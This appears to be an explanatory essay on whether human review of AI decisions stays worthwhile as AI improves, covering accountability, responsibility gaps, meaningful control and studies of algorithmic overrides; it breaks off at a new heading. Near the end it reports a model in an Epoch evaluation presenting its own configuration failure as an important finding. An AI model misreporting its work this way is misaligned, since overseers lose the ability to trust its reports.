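# Human review of AI decisions: is it still worth having as AI improves?

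## What a human reviewer of AI decisions does, and what the role is for

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system recommends what to do in a particular case, and a person approves, changes or rejects the recommendation before it takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, welfare agencies and armed forces use versions of it, often because a law or an internal policy requires it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) noted that more than forty government policies demanded human oversight or involvement in decisions made with algorithms. The most familiar reason for such rules is that a person might catch the AI's mistakes. That reason weakens as the mistakes become rarer, so it matters what else the person is there to do.

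A claims officer at an insurance company might review 200 claims a day. An AI system has read each file and recommended that the insurer pay, pay in part or refuse, and the customer hears nothing until the officer approves or changes the recommendation. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 2.4 minutes per claim. Suppose the system gets 190 of the 200 right. On the simplest account of her job, she must find the other ten, without knowing how many errors there are, and leave the 190 unchanged.

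### In, on and out of the loop

The officer is a human in the loop because a decision cannot take effect until she has acted on it. If the insurer lets the system pay and refuse claims by itself while she watches the queue and can stop any item, she becomes a human on the loop. If she can no longer watch the queue or stop items, she is out of the loop (some writers say "off the loop").

Much of this vocabulary developed in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and those that fire with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), writing about the US Department of Defense, describes much the same usage. But Human Rights Watch already saw that the labels could mislead. It classed some weapons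 with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous, because the operator's supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. A claims officer watching twenty thousand automatic decisions scroll past would be in a similar position.

Usage also varies. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in an individual decision as "in the loop", including many people others would describe as "on the loop". Their definition deliberately does not require the person to be competent, because lawmakers regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job.

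*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role rather than her position. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent or alter them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the officer went home ill at noon. The afternoon's claims would wait for her if she were a gate, but would all go out without her if she were a switch.

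The difference can depend on one easily missed setting. Suppose an officer used to have to approve each recommendation, and now each one takes effect after an hour unless she objects. She has the same screen and the same files, and the change moves the system up only one step on a well-known scale of automation levels from 2000. Baum and Laux argue that it is a change in kind, because a payment that used to be blocked if she did nothing now goes through.

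On their account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, so an officer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without reading anything is still in the loop. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without assessing them, so that the system in effect decides. Baum and Laux deny that being in the loop makes her an overseer, a word they reserve for someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A good switch can therefore protect people better than a bad gate does. For example, a colleague who reviews ten unusual claims a day, with the time and authority to stop them, may do more for customers than the officer who must sign off on all 200.

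Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They treat the person who checks single outputs as one of at least three layers of oversight. In the insurer's case, the others might be an analyst who tracks the system's errors over months and can have it retrained, and a compliance officer who enforces legal duties. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

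### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

"Responsibility" in that warning could mean several things. Suppose the system recommends refusing a valid claim for a flooded house, the officer approves the refusal, and the family spends the winter elsewhere.

Accountability is the duty to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, such as the family or a regulator, and to face consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for the harm or bear a penalty. A person is morally responsible if they can fairly be blamed, which most philosophers think requires some knowledge of what they were doing and some control over it. These three can fall on different parties. The officer may have to write the explanation while the company pays the compensation, and the person who most deserves blame may be the manager who set the quota of 200.

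Crootof and colleagues list all three as things a human in the loop might be there to supply. They add that the person might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The claims officer has the power, but with 2.4 minutes a file she probably doesn't have the time.

The officer's judgement is also open to doubt because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that this bias leads to two kinds of error when the system is imperfect. The officer may overlook a forged invoice because the system did not flag it (an omission error), or refuse a valid claim because the system recommended refusal, even with the proof of purchase in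 front of her (a commission error).

Reviewers can also lose independence in a subtler way, through long practice. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position may differ in whether they form their judgement alongside the system or through it. An officer who has spent years looking at risk scores may come to judge claims much as the system scores them. If she does, her agreement with the system is weak evidence that it is right.

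### Nine reasons for having a reviewer

People who call for a human in the loop seldom specify what they want that person to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, but they describe the list as illustrative and note that one person often fills several roles. They stress that not all nine aim at accuracy. The sorting in the right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions.

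| Role | What the claims officer would be there to do | Does it depend on her improving accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, ill-fitting or biased recommendations | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over, or halt payments, when the system fails | Only during a failure |
| Justificatory | Give the customer reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a person, and not only a machine, dealt with the customer | Not in its strong form |
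| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No |
| Stand-in | Show that the insurer has done something about the risks of automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the flow of decisions | No |
| Warm-body | Keep her job | No |
| Interface | Turn the customer's story into inputs, and outputs into plain words | Mostly not |

The corrective role is the one that improvements in AI directly threaten. If the system's mistakes fall from ten a day to one, the officer can correct at most one mistake a day instead of ten, while the number of correct recommendations she could wrongly overturn rises from 190 to 199.

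The case for human correction is strong when a system is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers added, and many accusations were still wrong after review.

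Two parts of the reviewer's corrective role hold up better than error-spotting as AI improves. One is fitting a general recommendation to a particular person. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, but a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness may refuse them. The other is correcting bias, since a recommendation can fit the data accurately and still reproduce an injustice recorded in the data. A system may improve its average score on past cases without fixing either problem.

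Better AI only partly weakens the case for keeping the officer for resilience. A more reliable system fails less often, so the officer takes over less often, but someone still has to be able to pay claims when it stops working.

The remaining roles require different things of the reviewer, and some require very little. Crootof and colleagues observe that to justify a decision honestly, she needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not the power to change it. To add friction, she only has to be slower than a computer. A regulator worried about high-frequency trading, for example, could require human approval of each trade to slow trading down. For the strong version of the dignitary role, it is enough that she is human, because on this view letting a machine alone settle something important about a person treats that person as an object. In the weaker version, she protects dignity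 through work that belongs to other roles, by hearing the customer out or noticing what is unusual in the case. Crootof and colleagues also suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

Holding a reviewer accountable is honest when she has real authority and can answer for what she decides. Without that authority, she may be there dishonestly, to take the blame as what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", and she only has to be present to serve that purpose. The stand-in role requires similarly little of a reviewer, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill it.

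People also present one role as another. Members of a profession who want to protect their jobs have an obvious motive to argue that they are needed to catch the AI's errors. That may be true for a while, but as AI improves, the errors become rarer and the motive remains. If the officers' union has argued only from error correction, it will then lose the argument, even if there were other good reasons to keep the officers. Better AI can also weaken the other roles indirectly, for instance by becoming good enough at conversation to take over the interface role, but greater accuracy alone does not give the family with the flooded house anyone to question.

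### The MABA-MABA trap

It is easy to expect too much of human review, even in its corrective role. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at") for the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the person's flexibility with the machine's consistency and tirelessness.

The comparison goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The original comparison had eleven statements, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). Six covered things that people did better than the machines of the day, including improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The other five covered things machines did better, such as routine tasks, deduction and doing many things at once. The acronym dates from 1970.

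Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many who borrowed their list. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and they urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic equipment and take over when it broke down. By 1962 Fitts was saying that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation of how designers divide up work, automating what machines do better and leaving the rest to people. That defence may well be right, but it does not support the assumption that Crootof and colleagues attack, because a correct description of who does what does not show how well people and machines will work together.

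Combining people and software creates new ways to fail. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot software switched off less than a second before a crash, returning control to the driver. People deal with strange objects in the road better than software does, but not with less than a second's notice. The claims officer faces a slower version of this problem. The system handles the routine work and leaves her to watch for rare mistakes for hours, which people do badly.

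Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the person and the machine as one system, and they point to places where this already happens. US railway rules, for example, require the designers of certain train-control equipment to give operators adequate warning before they must act and timely feedback on what the automation has done and why, protections that few claims officers can count on.

### Four positions

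The human side of the 1951 list is now much shorter. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's system Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is no longer safe to assume that a reviewer reasons better than the system she reviews. An insurer still has to measure how accurate a particular system is on its own claims.

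People disagree about the officer's role. Some think that, however good the system is, people harmed by a decision should be able to demand an explanation from a human who has something to lose. Others think a person must judge because some decisions depend on circumstances or values that accuracy scores don't capture. Critics of both views reply that reviewers just approve what the system recommends, and that an officer with 200 files a day neither judges the cases nor meaningfully answers for them. The most radical view is that better systems should act alone. If the AI is right more often than the officer and she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, her changes will tend to make decisions worse for customers.

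## The argument that a person must answer for the decision

The family whose flood claim the insurer wrongly refused will want the money. They may also want to know who refused the claim and why, and to see some consequence for whoever was careless. Those wishes do not depend on how often the system goes wrong, and the argument for a reviewer that rests on them has two premises and a conclusion:

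1. If a decision can seriously harm people, there must be somebody whom they can question, blame and sanction.
2. An AI system cannot be that somebody.
3. Therefore a person must stand behind each such decision.

Compensation doesn't fully meet the demand for someone answerable. Even if the insurer automatically repaid every wrong refusal with interest, the family might still feel that nobody there had taken their case seriously. Sparrow (2007) gives that feeling a philosophical basis in *Killer Robots*, an article about autonomous weapons. He thinks the least an army owes the enemies it kills is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that an army that doesn't do this treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. A refused insurance claim is much less serious, but the family could make a similar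 complaint.

A person accepts responsibility for a decision by committing, before the outcome is known, to explain it and bear the consequences. An officer does this when she signs a refusal in her own name. If the insurer instead waits for a complaint and then picks a name from the staff list, the family has someone to blame, but nobody accepted responsibility while the decision could still have been different. This is probably the best reason to put a person inside the process instead of relying on an investigator to establish afterwards who was responsible.

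A current AI system will answer questions about a refusal, perhaps more fluently than the officer would, but it has nothing to lose if it is held answerable for the decision. Sparrow argues that people could hold a machine morally responsible only if they could punish it, and that they could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that might move them to sympathy or remorse. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition, though he does not try to settle the matter. The insurer can retrain or delete its system, but that repairs a fault without punishing anyone.

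Pope Leo XIV defended a version of this position on 30 October 2026, at a meeting on AI organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he called machines tools and not persons. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people now propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm dealing with a faceless entity. For example, if the claims system were a legal person with its own insurance fund, the family could sue it and collect without the people who built and deployed it having to come forward.

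Leo XIV also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human control that is effective, informed and responsible. Control by a reviewer who merely signs would be neither effective nor informed. Looking beyond individual reviewers, he said that perhaps the most urgent need was for institutions with independent supervision and clear ways to challenge decisions about AI and remedy the harm they cause.

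### The responsibility gap

If an AI system cannot answer for a decision, a person has to, but perhaps no person fairly can. Matthias (2004) introduced the term for this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual, written or implied, marks the boundary between their responsibilities. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator can control it, and by using the machine he accepts responsibility for the results.

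Matthias finds two conditions behind this practice. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts (the control condition). He argues that machines that learn while in use undermine both conditions.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nothing malfunctioned either, since a system that learns by trial and error will make some errors in normal operation. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling the system without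 a proper warning, but that is different from being responsible for the delay.

People sometimes accept that no one is to blame for a harm. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in fields such as medicine and transport, where people expect someone to answer for harm. In his view, good average performance doesn't solve this problem. Even if 97 per cent of elevators were guaranteed to run close to their best, it would still be unclear who is responsible for the others. On this reasoning, more accurate AI would make such cases rarer, but there would still be no one to hold responsible when they occurred.

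In a footnote, Matthias considered human review of a program that diagnosed lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. He called it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejected the idea because the program was meant for places without experts, and nobody would need the machine if an expert sat beside it. He dismissed it too quickly, since hospitals and insurers now routinely use AI alongside experts, to save them work or to notice what they miss. He also argued, more convincingly, that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they have or works too fast for them. The claims officer may face both difficulties.

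Sparrow finds a similar gap by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. Blaming them, he writes, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thinks it also becomes unfair to blame the commanding officer once a weapon really chooses its own targets. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but a shell does not choose whom to hit. That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

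This argument depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons, so their commanders remained responsible. The responsibility gap he describes concerns machines that he compares to child soldiers, able to act on their own but not fit to take the blame. A program that scores claims by criteria the insurer chose is much closer to a long-range weapon than to a child soldier. This is less true of an AI agent that gathers its own evidence, questions the customer and decides which facts matter.

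Sparrow also thought that requiring human approval of each attack would solve the problem for a while. He expected armies to abandon it, because battles were speeding up and the radio link to a human overseer was an obvious target for the enemy. He thought a version of the problem remains even when a person has the last word, and this point matters more for civilian uses. Suppose an AI turns a fighter pilot's radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and the pilot fires at a friend marked as a foe. The pilot made the decision but had no means of checking the icons. A claims officer who reads only the system's summary of each file is in much the same position. She could think hard about the flooded house and still refuse the claim because the summary wrongly described it as unoccupied.

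### The wish to punish

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates two problems that Matthias had treated together. The first is that no one has to pay compensation. Danaher thinks the law can fix this fairly easily, for instance by making companies pay without proof of fault or by setting up insurance funds. The second is that no one deserves punishment, which is much harder to fix.

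Danaher argues that as robots do more, people will want to punish someone for the harm they cause when nobody deserves it. When people suffer harm they look for a culprit, and experiments suggest that they will punish someone who breaks a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to base the punishment on what the person deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm in total, even if each of them is safer than the human it replaced. But on the usual view, someone deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states this requires. Their makers will often have neither intended nor foreseen the harm, and any blame they do deserve may be spread thinly over a large team.

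A firm believer in deserved punishment could reply that there is then no injustice, since nobody guilty has escaped. Danaher grants this, but he worries that people whose wish to punish is unsatisfied may make a scapegoat of someone. Fining the company may not satisfy them. He points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people called for individual bankers to suffer, not only their banks.

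Some people want a human reviewer so that there will be somebody to blame, but the reviewer may not deserve the blame. Her name is on the decision and the family affected by it can picture her, so they will probably be angry with her either way. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone."

### What meaningful control requires

A more constructive response is to ask what kind of control would make a person fairly responsible, and to design systems so that someone has it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) do this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person there might just press a button by reflex when a light comes on, be able to influence only the parts of the process that don't matter morally, or misunderstand what the system can do.

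They build on the idea of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the debate about free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own decision process and that process responds to reasons, even if she could not have changed the outcome. Suppose the officer reads the policy and refuses a claim because floods are excluded, but would have paid if they were covered. She has guidance control of her refusal even if, unknown to her, a fault in the payment software would have blocked the money anyway.

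Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. That person has to understand what the system can do and to appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

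Suppose the insurer's directors want to pay every valid claim. If the system rejects the claim for the flooded house because earlier claims from that street led to disputes, it fails the tracking condition, even though the officer signed the decision. If the system responds to the right reasons but nobody at the insurer understands how it handles unusual policies, it fails the tracing condition.

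As AI improves, the tracking condition may become easier to meet and the tracing condition harder. A more capable system could respond to the insurer's reasons more faithfully than a tired officer does, but fewer people might understand what it can do. Neither condition, as stated, requires a person to act on each decision. Someone who understands the system and has authority over it could satisfy the tracing condition for all 200 claims, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that high levels of machine autonomy can and should go together with human control.

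### Replies to the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys this debate and contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. Several of the best-known replies lean towards the deflationist view.

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander who decides whether to send an autonomous weapon has a morally important kind of control over the harm it does, even without choosing its targets. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that everyday ideas about responsibility hold up when technology complicates a case. Those ideas do seem to apply even when a person doesn't choose who is harmed. If someone lets their nervous dog loose in a playground and it bites a child, the parents will blame the owner.

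In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that the gap exists, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. *The Accountability Horizon* describes the responsibility he has in mind as corrective and forward-looking. For the insurer, that would mean finding out what went wrong and changing the system. This would satisfy a family that mainly wants to spare others the same experience, but it would do less for one that wants someone to admit wronging them.

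*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a simpler reply. However a machine behaves later, a person decided to start it, and without that decision there would have been no harm. Even Sparrow's commander can therefore be to blame. But by that reasoning, a technician who restarts the insurer's servers each morning could also be to blame for the harm that follows. The commander differs from the technician in knowing roughly what the weapon may do and having the authority to keep it on the ground, so the reply still needs the conditions that Matthias set out.

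Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that respect for the people killed in war does not require an individual to be responsible for every death, and that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. An insurer might similarly argue that its system refuses fewer valid claims than officers used to, and that no group of customers bears an unfair share of the mistakes. That is a serious defence of using the system, but the insurer would still need someone who must explain the mistakes and put them right.

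These replies make it hard to believe that nobody is ever responsible for what a learning machine does. Himmelreich's commander is responsible, and a company that took a foreseeable risk with its customers often is too. But they are responsible because they chose, built or deployed the system. If they already answer for its decisions, the insurer does not need the claims officer to do so.

### Whether a reviewer fills the gap

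Where there is a real gap in responsibility, adding a reviewer closes it only if she meets the conditions for responsibility that no one else met. An officer who has 2.4 minutes per file and cannot see the evidence behind the summary does not know the facts of the case. If her manager questions every override and no approvals, she also has little freedom to choose. The family then knows who signed the decision, but she cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

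*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this as a discrepancy between role responsibility, which covers the duties an operator is accountable for, and causal responsibility, which is the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. If the officer must answer for 200 claims and changes the recommendation in two, the other 198 decisions would have been the same without her. These counts do not measure her moral responsibility. If she examined the 198 and would have changed any that were wrong, she had guidance control of them. The record cannot show whether she did, because it would be identical if a colleague had approved the same 198 without reading them.

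The design of the task also matters. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a person who can only accept or stop the machine's output, one who completes the decision at the end, for example by choosing among options, and one who works back and forth with the machine throughout. They favour the back-and-forth design because it gives the person more chances to notice problems and use her own judgement. But the more often she intervenes, the harder it becomes to predict the process or to reconstruct afterwards how it reached its result. The officer might then deserve more of the responsibility but find it harder to tell the family exactly why they lost.

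The phrase "human in the loop" hides all these differences. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its use to greenwashing, and advises asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. An insurer that cannot answer these questions has not yet given its customers anyone who meets the knowledge and control conditions.

Better AI can make the knowledge condition harder to meet, even for a conscientious officer with plenty of time. If the system gets ten claims in 200 wrong, she has good reason to look into a refusal that seems odd. If it gets only one wrong, an odd refusal is more likely to be correct for reasons she hasn't understood, and deferring may be sensible. If the family then asks why she refused, her honest answer is that the system is nearly always right. That may be a good reason for the refusal, but it is about the system's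 reliability and not about their house. Whoever tested the system and decided to rely on it can best defend that reason.

However, checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a better system might point the officer to the policy clause and the photograph that decide the claim. She could then confirm the refusal herself and explain it in her own words. This works for decisions that depend on a few facts a person can verify, but much less well when the recommendation rests on a pattern across thousands of earlier claims.

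### Answering for the system or for the case

Even if somebody must answer for every decision, somebody need not review each one for that reason, because one person can answer for many decisions. An airline executive may be answerable for the safety of flights she never boarded, and the manager who chose the claims system and set its limits and the quota of 200 could answer for all its refusals. Some financial rules already assign responsibility to named senior managers.

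Danaher considers a similar proposal, based on the military idea of command responsibility. The senior managers of a company that releases autonomous robots would know in advance that they would answer for what the robots did. This might make them more cautious, and the warning would make it fairer to blame them later, though Danaher notes that the results can still clash with people's sense of what someone deserves. Some philosophers have proposed a stronger "blank check" for military robots, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do, even without any other causal link to it.

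With the blank check, taking responsibility is still an act, and someone with more power than a claims officer performs it. But accepting responsibility is not enough without knowledge and control. If it were, the insurer could pay a stranger to accept the blame for everything. A manager is a better candidate to the extent that she knows how often the system fails and on which kinds of claim, and can restrict it or switch it off.

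Without more information, such a manager cannot tell the family why the system refused their claim. She can defend a policy under which some valid claims will fail, but the family asked about their own house. If they complained, someone with more time than the officer had could reopen the file. The family would then get an explanation from a person who had looked at their case, but only after the harm, and only if they knew enough to complain.

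The case for having a person answer for a decision before it takes effect is therefore strongest where nobody can undo the harm, or where the people harmed are unlikely to find out or object. The family can still get their money in the spring, though they can't get back the winter they spent elsewhere, but no appeal would help the soldiers in Sparrow's example.

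## The argument that some decisions need human judgement

A senior manager who answers for all the insurer's refusals may never have looked at any of them. Many people want the claims officer to see each file because they think a good decision takes judgement, and that only a person has it. "Judgement" can stand for four different claims:

1. The officer knows facts about the case that the system lacks.
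2. She can see when a rule should bend.
3. The decision involves a choice between values, which no prediction can settle.
4. The insurer owes the customer a hearing by another person.

A customer who complains that a computer can't judge her claim may mean that it didn't have the plumber's report. Or she may mean that a computer shouldn't decide her claim, even with all the evidence. Giving the system the plumber's report would resolve only the first complaint.

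### Facts the system lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to estimate a 90 per cent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would then disregard the equation's prediction. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and none occurred in the hundreds of cases used to build it.

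Crootof and colleagues' example of a patient who refuses blood transfusions is a medical version of the broken leg. The risk estimate is wrong for that patient, and the paper adds that it would also be wrong in a place where no blood is available. A hospital with no blood can correct the estimate for all its patients at once, but someone has to ask each patient whether they would refuse a transfusion.

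The broken leg in Meehl's example is unusually good grounds for an override, because anyone can verify the fracture and it nearly guarantees that the professor will stay at home. A claims officer's impression that a customer sounded evasive on the phone has neither advantage. Meehl did not intend the example as a general licence to overrule equations. The book it comes from reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and statistical methods, and the statistics did as well or better in nearly all of them.

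*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses a real case with the same structure, reported by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the error until a conscientious official looked into it. The story has a strong intuitive pull towards having such an official in every housing office.

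Huq resists that conclusion. The official will also meet applicants with plausible stories whom the system was right to refuse. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and the official has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines. Money, education and class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. If an Elizabeth succeeds, she may take a benefit that would otherwise have gone to someone in need. Huq would rather repair the data for everyone than have officials supply missing facts one applicant at a time, since case-by-case fixes can keep a bad system going.

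His remedy works for mistakes that recur, such as database errors that mix up people with similar names. It works less well for broken legs, because each kind of surprise is too rare for anyone to have planned for it. Surprises may still be common overall, and an officer with 200 files could meet a different one every day.

### What happens when people overrule a prediction

If reviewers mostly overruled predictions for reasons as good as a broken leg, their overrides would improve results. Economists have checked whether overrides improved results with the statistical tools of the 2010s, which made predictions from fixed lists of facts such as age and criminal record.

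Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They trained a program on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013. Comparing the program with the judges was hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. To get around this, they used differences in strictness between judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The program can choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail, and the records show how the remaining 80 behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge.

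In the simulations, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. No judge in the study had the program's advice, so these figures are not direct evidence about overrides.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did have an algorithm's advice and could reject it. Their data cover bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards, and their methods allow for the same gap in the records. 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

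Hiring managers did no better on average. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, at different times across 130 locations. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. After a location adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, and some did so much more often than others. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but it matters a great deal to firms that lose staff quickly, and managers who were good at judging applicants would be expected to improve it.

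Other studies of criminal justice point the same way. Huq cites two in which probation officers' overrides made a risk assessment less accurate, and he concludes that human review generally seems to add errors. I would put more weight on how much the judges differed than Huq could in 2020. Their average result is a good reason not to let everyone override, but a tenth of them were skilled, so it is a poor reason to forbid all overrides.

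Angelova and colleagues found signs that the better judges drew on relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to vivid events than other judges did. Every judge sees things in the courtroom that no database records. If a defendant's employer comes to vouch for him, that probably bears on whether he will return to court, but a smirk from the defendant probably doesn't. Overriding the algorithm helps when the judge can tell which of these observations are relevant.

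People who make these decisions get little feedback to learn from. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether he would have come back to court, and a manager rarely hears how a rejected applicant did elsewhere. A claims officer learns that a refusal was wrong only if the customer challenges it.

Some overrides have little to do with judgement. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges have less to fear from a mistake when they can point to a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice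 to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, although they presumably knew no more about the defendants than they had a month earlier. They went back to normal shortly after the election, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Systems that can read the whole file

Courts still use fixed-list tools like these, but newer AI systems can take in much more information. A bail algorithm with no field for a broken leg cannot use the doctor's remark, whereas a current language model can read the doctor's letter and work out that the professor is staying in. Each document the insurer gives the system therefore reduces the officer's advantage in facts. She still has an advantage when a fact is in no document, because a customer will tell her things on the phone that he would not think to write on a form. She keeps that advantage only if the insurer does not give the phone calls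 to an AI agent as well.

Current AI systems still fall short in interpreting the facts they have in some professional work. The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two best models met 65 per cent of that standard on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment and set a limit on output so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, although it had all the evidence it needed to spot the mistake.

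In the November results, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so an insurer could not have predicted the difference from their test scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could be a problem if an insurer used them to check another system's decisions.

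Epoch's tasks are very different from flood claims, and a model that does worse than a good researcher with time to think might still do better than an officer with 2.4 minutes. The models' limits also change. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

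### When a rule should bend

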